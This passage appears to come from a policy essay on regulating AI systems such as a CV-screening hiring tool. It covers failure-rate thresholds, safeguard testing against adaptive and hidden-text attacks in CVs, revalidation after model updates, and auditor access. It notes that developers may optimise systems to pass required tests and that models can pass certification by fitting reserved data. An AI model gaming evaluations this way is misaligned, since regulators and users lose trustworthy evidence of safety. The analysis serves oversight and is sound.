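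A regulator can still learn more from such an argument than from an attack success rate, because the argument links each conclusion to the claims it depends on. If the regulator doubts that the harmful requests were representative, it can see which conclusions are also in doubt. A safety case for the hiring tool could be much simpler, but problems would need to be fixed faster. If applications for a nursing post close after three weeks, a fix that takes a month comes too late for everyone who applied.

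### Numerical thresholds or duties about process

In *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), Levy and Perl propose that an authority first set an acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions it applies to. A statistical test would then show whether a system stays below that rate. They compare this to a speed limit, which accepts some accidents in return for mobility. A public limit would also make a company's claim possible to refute, since anyone with access could repeat the test.

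Levy and Perl use the example of a car's automatic braking system. They adopt aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and say that a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the necessary sample size in advance. To bring the margin of error down to one in a billion with 99% confidence, the formula requires about 2.3 × 10^18 samples, which nobody could collect. A margin of error of half a percentage point would require about 92,000. The method also assumes that certain model scores follow a normal distribution, which they often don't when text contains typing errors. They make no claim about deliberate attacks.

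Common thresholds could also make companies easier to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that frontier developers have set their thresholds for dangerous capabilities with little justification, and that outsiders often can't compare or audit them. A company can then claim to meet commitments similar to its competitors' while taking greater risks. The AI Security Institute writes in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that thresholds for measured safeguard effectiveness would allow transparent decisions about releasing a model.

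*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) warns that developers optimise systems to pass a required test instead of making them safe. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people are rewarded for improving it. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a high score may mean only that a test has become too easy or that its questions have leaked into the training data. *Lost in Vagueness* notes that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. It proposes separate standards for each field, supported by a repository of current methods that providers can add to.

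Requirements about process go out of date more slowly, because a duty to test against current attacks doesn't specify which attacks. But companies can meet them superficially. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that providers left to make the hard choices themselves may fall back on routine model comparisons that ignore the harm particular errors cause.

*Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the provider declares a threshold and justifies it, but can't go below a minimum for its field:

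$$\tau=\max(\tau_{\text{floor}},\ \tau_{\text{claimed}}-\delta)$$

Here τ is the pass rate the system must reach, and δ is how far below the claimed performance the provider considers tolerable. If a provider claims 94% and tolerates a loss of 2 points, its system must reach 92%, unless the minimum is higher. If the minimum is 90%, a provider that claims only 85% must still reach 90%. The minimum, which someone still has to choose, matters most because without it providers could lower their own target by claiming less or tolerating a larger loss.

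Numerical limits are easier to defend for accidental failures than for attacks. To test for accidental failures, an authority could draw fresh CVs each time and keep them private, which would make the test hard to optimise for. Whether a model met a limit on the attack success rate would depend mostly on which attack was used, as the retests by Nasr's team showed. For attacks, an authority could more usefully set a minimum amount of independent adaptive testing and a deadline for fixing weaknesses. It could enforce both, although a careless team could spend the required hours without testing the model well.

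### When a new attack appears

A test result describes one version of a system on one date, but Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout a system's life. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) recommends a rule from DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools, under which an approval lapses after a change unless the applicant shows that it is still valid. The paper proposes that AI governance documents state which events end their validity, how long they stay valid if none of those events occurs, and who must start the review. It finds no current AI governance instrument that does this.

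For the hiring tool, the events could include a new version of the language model, a new CV format and the publication of an attack that works on similar tools. Someone has to follow developments outside the company to learn of such an attack. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* also lists newly discovered ways around safeguards among the outside developments that matter for testing.

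### When the supplier updates the model

An update can change far more than its developer intended. Usama and Qadir (2026) note in *Where Did the Update Go?* that, for systems that keep learning, the AI Act exempts some changes from a new assessment if the provider specified them in the original one. This exemption presupposes evidence that an update changed only what the provider declared.

To get such evidence, they have the developer define a set of inputs *E* where behaviour may change, and commit to it before training. Then they run the old and new models on the same traffic and measure the "leakage", the share of decisions that change outside *E*:

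$$\lambda=\Pr\big[d_{\text{new}}(x)\neq d_{\text{old}}(x)\mid x\notin E\big]$$

The test only compares two models, so it doesn't require knowing the right answers. When Usama and Qadir used a common fine-tuning method to update models for a particular subject or policy, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared set. One medical update changed 9.9% of decisions on other subjects but raised accuracy on those subjects by 1.1 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would have given no warning.

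Also training the new model to keep the old one's decisions on unlabelled prompts sharply reduced leakage. A few hundred to a few thousand samples were then enough to certify leakage below 5%. The method suits decisions such as multiple-choice answers. It didn't work for open-ended chat, where grouping requests differently for processing changed the substance of 11% to 21% of responses even when the model was unchanged.

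A shortlist is a set of yes-or-no decisions, so the software company could use this approach. If the supplier's update isn't meant to affect hiring, every changed decision counts as leakage. A limit of 5% would allow a different outcome for one applicant in 20, which seems too many. If the decisions on 300 random CVs all stayed the same, that would put the rate of changed decisions below about 1%. But the comparison doesn't show which model decided correctly. Ordinary CVs also hardly test resistance to attack, so the company would have to repeat its tests with hidden text in the CVs.

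The company could also test the update separately for each language or type of post, and keep the old model where the new one might be worse. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) develops this idea, but its plan for testing large models has no results yet. The paper warns developers not to keep adjusting a model against the data reserved for certification, because the model would eventually pass by fitting those examples.

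Both methods require access to the old model after the new one appears. The software company's written agreement with its supplier would therefore have to guarantee a period when both versions are available. The AI Act encourages the EU's AI Office to recommend template terms for such agreements, but according to Punzi and colleagues the office hasn't published any yet.

### When auditors can't see the defence

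An outside auditor who sees only a model's answers can prove that an attack works. If the auditor finds no working attack, the defence may be strong, or the auditor may know too little about it to break it. A real attacker might later learn how the defence works from a former employee or by trial and error.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore calls for auditors of leading developers to have deep but secure access to non-public information. Auditors don't always need a model's weights. The report describes an intermediate level called grey-box access, where an auditor might see output scores, the model's written reasoning or samples of internal logs.

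The software company can give an auditor this kind of access to its own filters and logs, but not to the safeguards inside the American developer's model. The auditor should state this limit in the report, because a failed attack may have been stopped by the developer's hidden filter. In that case, the hiring tool's protection depends on a component that the developer can change without the auditor noticing.
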